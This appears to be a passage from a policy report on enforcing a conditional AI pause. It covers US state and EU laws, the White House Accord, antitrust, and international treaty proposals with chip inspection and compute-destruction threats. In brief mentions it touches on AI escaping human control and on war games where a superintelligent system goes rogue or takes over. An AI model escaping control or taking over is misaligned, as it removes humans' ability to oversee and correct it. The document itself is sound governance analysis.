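The snapback was the most successful of these triggers, but it is a poor model for an AI pause in one respect. The countries that started it gave up relatively little when they imposed sanctions on Iran, while the parties enforcing a pause would also have to stop their own work. The 2013 cuts are closer, because Congress had to accept cuts to programmes it had chosen to fund, but they were much milder than a halt in training would be for an AI company.

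The larger difference from an AI pause is how much a party could gain by defecting. Overspending did not make France and Germany harder to punish, and Congress could still make the cuts it had avoided a year later. A large battleship takes years to build, so rivals have time to build their own. No party in these cases could have gained a decisive lead by defecting, as one might by defecting from an AI pause, yet several of the triggers still failed.

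One difference favours a pause. A developer that fears a catastrophe has its own reason to stop, whereas no finance minister expected a deficit of 4 percent to destroy the country.

Iran's nuclear programme comes closest of these cases to offering a decisive lead, since a nuclear weapon would have changed the balance of power and made Iran much harder to coerce. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without waiting for the snapback. The Europeans reported a breach two months later, and UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since the attacks. Powell's model predicts such attacks when one side expects the other to become too strong to bargain with.

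## Can law make a company's commitment binding?

In other fields, the automatic responses that lasted were mostly ones that the people they burdened couldn't cancel or could tolerate. An AI company can cancel a promise that exists only in its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A law can make this harder by penalizing a broken promise, letting an outsider judge whether the company broke it, and holding domestic rivals to the same rule.

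The rule for rivals may matter most. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops training for three months when its models reach a certain capability. If it stops alone, its nearest rival will have caught up by the time it restarts. If every company must stop for three months at that capability, the rival must stop too, and the leader keeps its lead. A common rule therefore lowers g, the gain from defecting, in the compliance condition. With g at 40, a company that put the added chance of catastrophe at 10 percent needed a sanction of about 25 to keep its promise. If a common rule halved g, a sanction of about 5 would be enough.

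### California's law and its 30-day rule

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework included a promise to halt training at some threshold, secretly continuing to train past it would be illegal. Falsely claiming to have stopped would be a separate violation, unless the company had reasonable grounds for the claim and made it in good faith.

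But the company can rewrite the framework at any time without anyone's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that expects to meet a trigger can therefore legally remove that trigger first.

Anthropic replaced its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect and published its reasons. The law would have required nothing more. It may not have covered the old promise, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

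SB 53 may discourage strict promises. A developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but the law sets no minimum for either and doesn't require a promise to halt. A company can be fined for continuing to train if it wrote "we will stop training", but probably not if it wrote "we may stop training", so a cautious lawyer would recommend "may".

The law is more useful against a company secretly breaking its commitment. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. These employees would probably be the first to know that their company had crossed a threshold without pausing.

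SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, was stricter than SB 53, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then weakened SB 53 itself by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

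### New York and Illinois

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers repealed that text before the ban took effect and replaced it with one close to California's.

The new version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to follow their own frameworks, but can change them under the same 30-day rule. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York only if they haven't filed a statement of their ownership and contact details or haven't paid their share of the regulator's expenses. The fine for not filing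 is $1,000 a day.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require developers to write and follow a framework until 1 January 2028, so Illinois has no framework to enforce before then. The amendment rule and maximum fines are the same as New York's.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also from 2028, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first in the United States. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. This is the closest any of the three states comes to an outside judge. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules, not whether the framework is strict enough.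 Because the audit is annual, the auditor could also find a crossed threshold many months too late.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Attorneys general may be able to seek court orders under older laws on unlawful business practices, but none of the new laws gives anyone a specific power to halt training or release because a model is dangerous.

### Europe's rule against going ahead

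The European Union comes closer to a legal pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must first fix this, which may mean adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or recalling the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the American state laws let the company's own document set the default.

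Each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement. But it must send the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update within five business days. The Commission can then challenge a weak standard under the AI Act. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing.

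The rule has gaps. Meta declined to sign the code, though it must still obey the act and can try to show compliance in another way. The Commission's strongest powers concern models on the European market, so a company could withhold a model from Europe, sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one. This makes the rule better suited to stopping a release than a training run.

### Fines compared with the cost of a delay

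A fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay more for breaking the rule than it would lose by obeying. If a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year and its next model would raise that by 10 percent, delaying the release by six weeks would cost it about $690 million in sales.

| Law | Largest fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Fine as a share of the sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
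| California | $1 million | 9 minutes | 0.1% |
| New York and Illinois, after a first violation | $3 million | 26 minutes | 0.4% |
| EU AI Act | $1.8 billion | 11 days | 260% |

The state fines are small even for the smallest developer the laws cover. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The laws set fines per violation, so a court might count each day as a separate violation. Even then, New York's fines for a six-week violation by the larger company would come to $124 million, less than a fifth of the sales it would lose by waiting.

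Only the European fine is large enough to change the decision by itself. The company would still do better to break the rule if it saw less than a 38 percent chance of paying the maximum. With a six-month delay, it would lose $3 billion in sales, more than the largest possible fine. These figures exclude the expenses a company saves by waiting and the lead it loses, which could be worth much more.

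However, the fine may be the smallest part of the punishment. Anthropic's draft listing documents laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If a court found that a company of that size had broken its own safety rules and its shares fell by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $20 billion. But investors might not react, or might even welcome a faster release. A regulator that wants a dependable pause therefore needs the power to order one. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but if it defies an order, a court can keep increasing the penalties and eventually jail the people responsible.

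### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposal

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

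The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. OpenAI signed it during its own eleven-day pause in training and evaluation, but the accord sets no threshold for triggering such a pause and no condition for ending one.

If the companies carry out the audits, their auditors will already know their systems and would be better placed to judge a trigger created by a later law, and the accord says its measures might eventually become law. A company that falsely claimed to have the controls could also face a case for deceiving consumers or, if it is listed, investors. But those laws punish misleading statements, so a company that openly dropped the controls would face little risk under them.

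Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". In November, he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

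The waiting period avoids much of the argument over ambiguous evidence, because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. Regulators would only have to decide whether it was much more powerful than the last one. That is easier to judge, but still open to dispute. But the wait ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. A 90-day wait would have ended before METR published its latest review of Anthropic's models.

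Giving officials the power to block training could fill this gap because, unlike the American laws, it would take the decision away from the company. But officials would have to interpret the same unclear tests as the company's own judges, under pressure from an industry that much of the economy depends on.

| Law or proposal | What it does about a pause | Who judges | Can a company change the rule? |
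|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enforces a pause if the company promised one | The company, then the attorney general and a court | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315, framework rules from 2028 | The same | The same, with a yearly outside audit | The same |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforces a halt when risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria | The company, then the Commission | Yes, but the Commission can object |
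| White House Accord | Nothing, though it calls for audits and oversight | The company's auditors and board | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Would impose a wait and let the government block training | The government | No |

### Would such a law only protect the leaders?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since the biggest companies often support regulation of their own industry. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the Illinois bill.

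In one form of regulatory capture, leading companies use rules to keep smaller competitors out. The state laws largely avoid this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework rules. A waiting period would also limit this risk, because it would delay the leading company first. A government power to block training is more worrying, because officials could use it to favour the companies they know best.

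It can also mean that companies get rules too weak to constrain them, and the evidence for this is better. The laws that survived have small fines and let companies amend their own promises, and California and New York both abandoned bans on dangerous releases. But weak rules are an argument for a stricter law, and Sacks used the charge against Amodei's plan, which is much stricter than anything the states have passed.

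### Can legislatures act in time?

When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. A federal law could weaken the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

Legislatures can move quickly when they agree. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, an Illinois senator filed the first amendment to the bill on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May, with votes of 52 to 5 and 110 to 0. But developers then had 19 months before they had to follow a framework, slightly longer than the whole period leading up to superhuman AI in Gan's scenario.

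This is a good reason to pass a conditional law early. A legislature could set the trigger and the response years ahead, and let a regulator update the technical details. New York's regulator will have some power to make rules. A California agency must review the definitions in that state's law every year, but it can only recommend changes.

### Can companies agree among themselves?

Companies could avoid the wait for legislation by signing a joint agreement, but antitrust law makes this risky. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to stop improving their products could easily count. Criminal fines under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, can reach $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for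 agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

An AI pause is meant to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced it. American courts may not accept this distinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Official encouragement isn't a reliable defence either. In 1940 the court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it.

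Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their plan for coordinated pausing. Companies can reduce the risk by asking the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. Joint lobbying is generally legal, so they can also lobby together for a law that requires the pause and then comply with it. This may be the most practical argument for legislation, because companies that all want to pause may still need a law that requires it.

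### Rivals abroad

A domestic law can hold back domestic companies while foreign ones continue. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major developer in the world. In practice, an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no offices or assets in the United States, and such a company might also fall below the revenue threshold.

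Amodei rejects a general pause because of this objection. He thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He would combine the domestic speed limits with export controls on AI chips and safety talks with China.

Whether this works depends partly on the size of the American lead. If it is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, two complete halts of 90 days would use it up. Amodei's waiting period should use up less of the lead, because developers could keep working without help from their newest model. But that help becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, so each wait would bring a foreign rival closer unless export controls slowed the rival or its government required a similar wait.

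## Could states hold one another to a conditional pause?

National laws can do little about foreign rivals, so the leading AI powers would have to agree on a pause, and each would have to trust the others to pause when the time comes. Two proposals, one from 2024 and one from 2026, would have them sign an agreement before any pause begins.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In late 2024 a nonprofit proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which builds on the if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended in *Science*. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere, would set that threshold. Existing AI and systems built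 for a single task, such as climate modelling, could continue. A developer could also go ahead with a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the system was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a limit taken from nuclear reactors.

The proposal does not specify what happens if the institutes disagree, and each institute belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each recognise 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either institute can start the pause, they catch 96 percent of dangerous models but also halt 36 percent of harmless ones. If both must agree, they halt only 4 percent of harmless models but miss 36 percent of dangerous ones.

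The release condition may be impossible to meet. A risk of 0.002 percent a year means one loss of control every 50,000 years on average. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the risk was that low, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Running thousands of copies at once wouldn't help much, because they would all share the same flaws. Developers would instead need a well-tested theory of why the system was safe, and nobody has one yet.

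### Plan A

The second proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is far more detailed. It is a scenario showing what its writers think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, described two pauses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first lasts about six months, while the countries set up their inspections. Training then resumes under a common ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. The second pause begins in the mid-2030s, when AI is about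 as good as the best human experts and the countries stop making it more capable. They keep adding copies of it, many of which work on alignment. The pause ends in about 2040, once they have solved alignment, but it can continue indefinitely if they haven't.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A (main pause) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI comes too close to loss of control | AI matches top human experts, near the limit of what people can control |
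| Who declares it | AI safety institutes | Governments, by negotiation |
| What halts | Potentially unsafe training | Work on more capable AI, but not the use of existing AI |
| How others check | Signatories verify one another, by means still to be settled | Declared chips, inspected data centres and published research |
| How it ends | Developers show that the risk is tiny | Researchers solve alignment |

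Plan A has detailed arrangements for inspection but hardly any for deciding when to stop. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue by phone until China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments would want to know how they will settle such disputes before letting a rival cripple their economies. Experts may never agree that a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of the scenario's authors replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the status quo.

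Hardware could make a pause the default, so that states would not have to decide later to stop. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips whose operating rules expire after perhaps three months. All the major powers would have to approve new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones. If the chips stopped working without valid rules, a government that wanted to continue would need majority support, much as continuing sanctions relief for Iran required a vote under the UN snapback mechanism.

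### Inspections that work before the trigger

Each country also needs to know what the other is doing with its chips. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Customer records help locate the rest, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. In the compliance condition, counting chips and inspecting data centres raise q, the chance that others can still punish a violation when they discover it.

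Chip smuggling makes a pause harder to verify. If China doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove to the United States that it isn't hiding them, even if both governments want a deal.

Inspectors can also check chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. For a batch of 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. Secret training projects need a very large number of chips, so testing works well against them. But a thief might need only one altered chip to copy a finished model, and testing would miss that chip 999 times in 1,000.

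Governments could start a crude version of these checks today by switching off the chips and sending people to confirm that they are cold, but that would cut off everyone who uses AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that getting monitored data centres working would take a crash programme of six to 18 months. If governments already had devices that limited a data centre to running existing models, they could stop training without interrupting customers. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

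*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that, with serious effort, inspectors could verify limits on data centres within a few years. One scheme would need purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate site that both sides trust to analyse the results without exposing secrets. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre in advance.

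Timing matters more than money, since building all this after the trigger could use up all the time available to respond. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and AI companies. The players repeatedly agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had gone rogue.

### Making the first defector's lead smaller

Detecting a violation helps only if the other countries can still respond to it. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that use a small security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor proves how the owner has used the chip under a verification agreement, and blocks forbidden uses under a ruleset agreement.

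In one model, two states can keep the present balance of power or race for a dominant position, which carries some risk of a catastrophe that severely harms both. If they agree not to race, whichever state breaks the agreement first improves its chance of winning. The key question in this model is which agreement improves that chance the least.

A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose a state values the present balance at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. It stays in the agreement if

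(1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning × 1.5 ≤ 1

| First defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe that would keep it in the agreement |
|---|---|
| 60% | None needed |
| 70% | 5% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 26% |

In Aarne and Petrie's own calculation, a government with a 75 percent chance of winning if it defected would stay in the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe at about 10 percent or more. An agreement that cut a defector's chance of winning from 90 to 70 percent could therefore hold between governments that saw much less danger. It would still fail if a government wanted to win badly enough. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1.5, the government with a 75 percent chance would stay only if it put the risk at 56 percent or more.

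Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report forbidden training would usually make a more stable agreement than chips that block it, even though blocking seems safer. If one state started racing under a reporting system, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. With blocking chips, a state might spend years secretly learning to disable the controls, then race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

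They make an exception for a breach so fast that it would be decisive before anyone could respond, perhaps within hours. They didn't think this was plausible in 2025, but it could become so if countries kept adding computing power during a pause.

### The threat to destroy computing power

Under Plan A, the countries would keep adding computing power. To stop a defector from using this growth to race faster, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new chips would need regular codes from its rival to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, where China could destroy them with less risk of a world war, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since signing.

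Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* sets out how much depends on this threat. It estimates that under Plan A, the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. On these rough figures, an acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Inspectors would have to notice the breach and a government would have to act on it within that time.

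A government might also decide not to act on a breach because it fears retaliation. That fear deters nuclear attacks, but here it would protect the state that broke the agreement. If the United States broke it, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead to the loss of its own. Suppose China considered that loss 30 percent as bad as a catastrophe. It would act only if it thought the American breach raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 30 percentage points. The more its economy depended on AI, the higher that threshold would be.

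China could also end up further behind. In the scenario, it has slightly more than half the United States' computing power by 2040. Both countries keep older chips in storage, out of each other's reach. After mutual destruction, China would have only a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

Kokotajlo wants destroying the data centres to be very expensive, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. Governments would deal with lesser violations through ordinary diplomacy. But he accepts that other countries might not dare to stop a new American president who went ahead with a project that was probably safe. The threat is therefore weakest when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when the parties are most likely to disagree about whether to pause. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat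 more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing power.

Operating licences would be less drastic. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only with a current licence, which any of several major powers could issue. No single rival could then shut down another country's chips. But a major power that wanted to defect could license its own chips, so these licences would mainly restrain smaller states.

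### Secret projects

Some computing power would escape any inspection. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The paper also estimates that a project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration.

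That estimate depends on how fast training methods improve. If they continue the trend Scher and colleagues cite, then just under four years after the deal, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips could do as much as all of those chips could on the day of the deal. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing improvements in methods and letting computing power grow instead, because a secret project can copy published methods but not data centres.

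However, the same growth in computing power that protects Plan A from secret projects also makes it more vulnerable to an open breach, because a government that broke the agreement could use its declared chips to advance quickly.

Forethought leans towards doing the opposite, at least at first, by stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres while methods slowly improve. Governments could add computing power later if they needed it, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers growth in hardware because nobody can uninvent a method, and because extra computing power would let developers use designs that are less efficient but easier to control.

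A cap on hardware seems the better starting point for a conditional pause, because it doesn't depend on a government's willingness to wreck its own economy. It would also slow the rate at which the response window shrinks. That shrinking limited the pause in Gan's main example to about 19 months, while Plan A's main pause lasts around five years.

### What the leader would do with its lead

A country may also break a pause out of fear of what its rival would do after winning. Suppose a state believes its rival is about to defect. Its chance of winning is 25 percent if it waits and 50 percent if it defects too. If winning is worth 1.5 and losing 0, defecting gains it 0.375, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe. If winning were worth only 1.2 and losing 0.6, the gain would be 0.15. Limiting how the winner can use its lead and giving the loser a share of the benefits both narrow the gap between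 winning and losing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It focuses mainly on preventing a country that fears such a threat from attacking the United States, but the same fear would also make a pause harder to maintain.

A public promise would help only a little. Breaking it might damage America's reputation, but that could seem trivial compared with lasting dominance over its rivals, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A new government may also have different intentions. In about two of the war games that began with something like Plan A, a new administration ended the slowdown and AI later took over. The slowdowns in those games had relied on crude limits on computing power, which also held back alignment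 research, so the long delay had achieved little by the time the new administration took office.

Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. These are more convincing than promises, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist. Patell and Guest think partial measures may be enough, because other countries aren't certain that AI would give the United States the power to dominate them, that the United States would want to abuse that power, or that its advantage would last.

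A leading state can also show it is serious by accepting a burden first. Kokotajlo now wishes his team had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. Regulating first would help China catch up slightly, but he thinks it would make China take the talks more seriously.

Sharing benefits gives the follower another reason to stay in the deal. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so developers in other countries can catch up. Other countries also get data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth it creates. In the compliance condition, this raises c, the value of continued cooperation. But Forethought warns that if the deal failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. An American government that expected this might refuse to sign. Access to AI services may be a better benefit than published methods, because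 the leader can cut off access after a violation but can't take back knowledge.

### Why the end must be agreed at the start

Governments also need to agree on how the pause will end. If they leave this until later, the country that expects to win a new race will argue that AI is now safe, and its rivals will disagree. A government that sees no acceptable way out may refuse to sign, or cheat later.

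Existing treaties give little guidance on how to decide when a pause should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them set criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit provisions mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave early.

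A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last year of the pause preparing to race. The governments could instead let experts decide when to end it. Scher and colleagues, for example, would wait for a consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work. But a government might care more about unemployment than the experts do, or accept more risk, so it may not want to leave the decision to them.

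Finke recommends that governments set up a new organisation at the start, which would spend a fixed first period working out the conditions for developing AI safely. The limit on training would rise in steps as developers met those conditions. This lets countries sign before they understand the technology well enough to write the final test. But it postpones the hardest negotiation until they have a better idea of who would benefit from a restart. They could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on how the organisation votes, and on whether the pause continues if it can't decide.

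Each country would also want a right to withdraw in an emergency. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than the notice periods in about 72 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements.

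The right to withdraw is another escape clause, and a country could use it just because it wanted to race. But leaving it out wouldn't guarantee that everyone stayed. International law allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up could be one. Countries may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid, as they have over North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A notice period would give the others time to respond to a country that leaves openly, though a country planning to cheat wouldn't give notice.

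Controlling the chip supply would make such emergencies less likely. Nearly all the companies that design and make advanced AI chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them, so the signatories could refuse to supply outsiders. This will stop working once someone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers, because inspectors won't be able to find every project. That is one reason Plan A aims to finish the safety work within about a decade.
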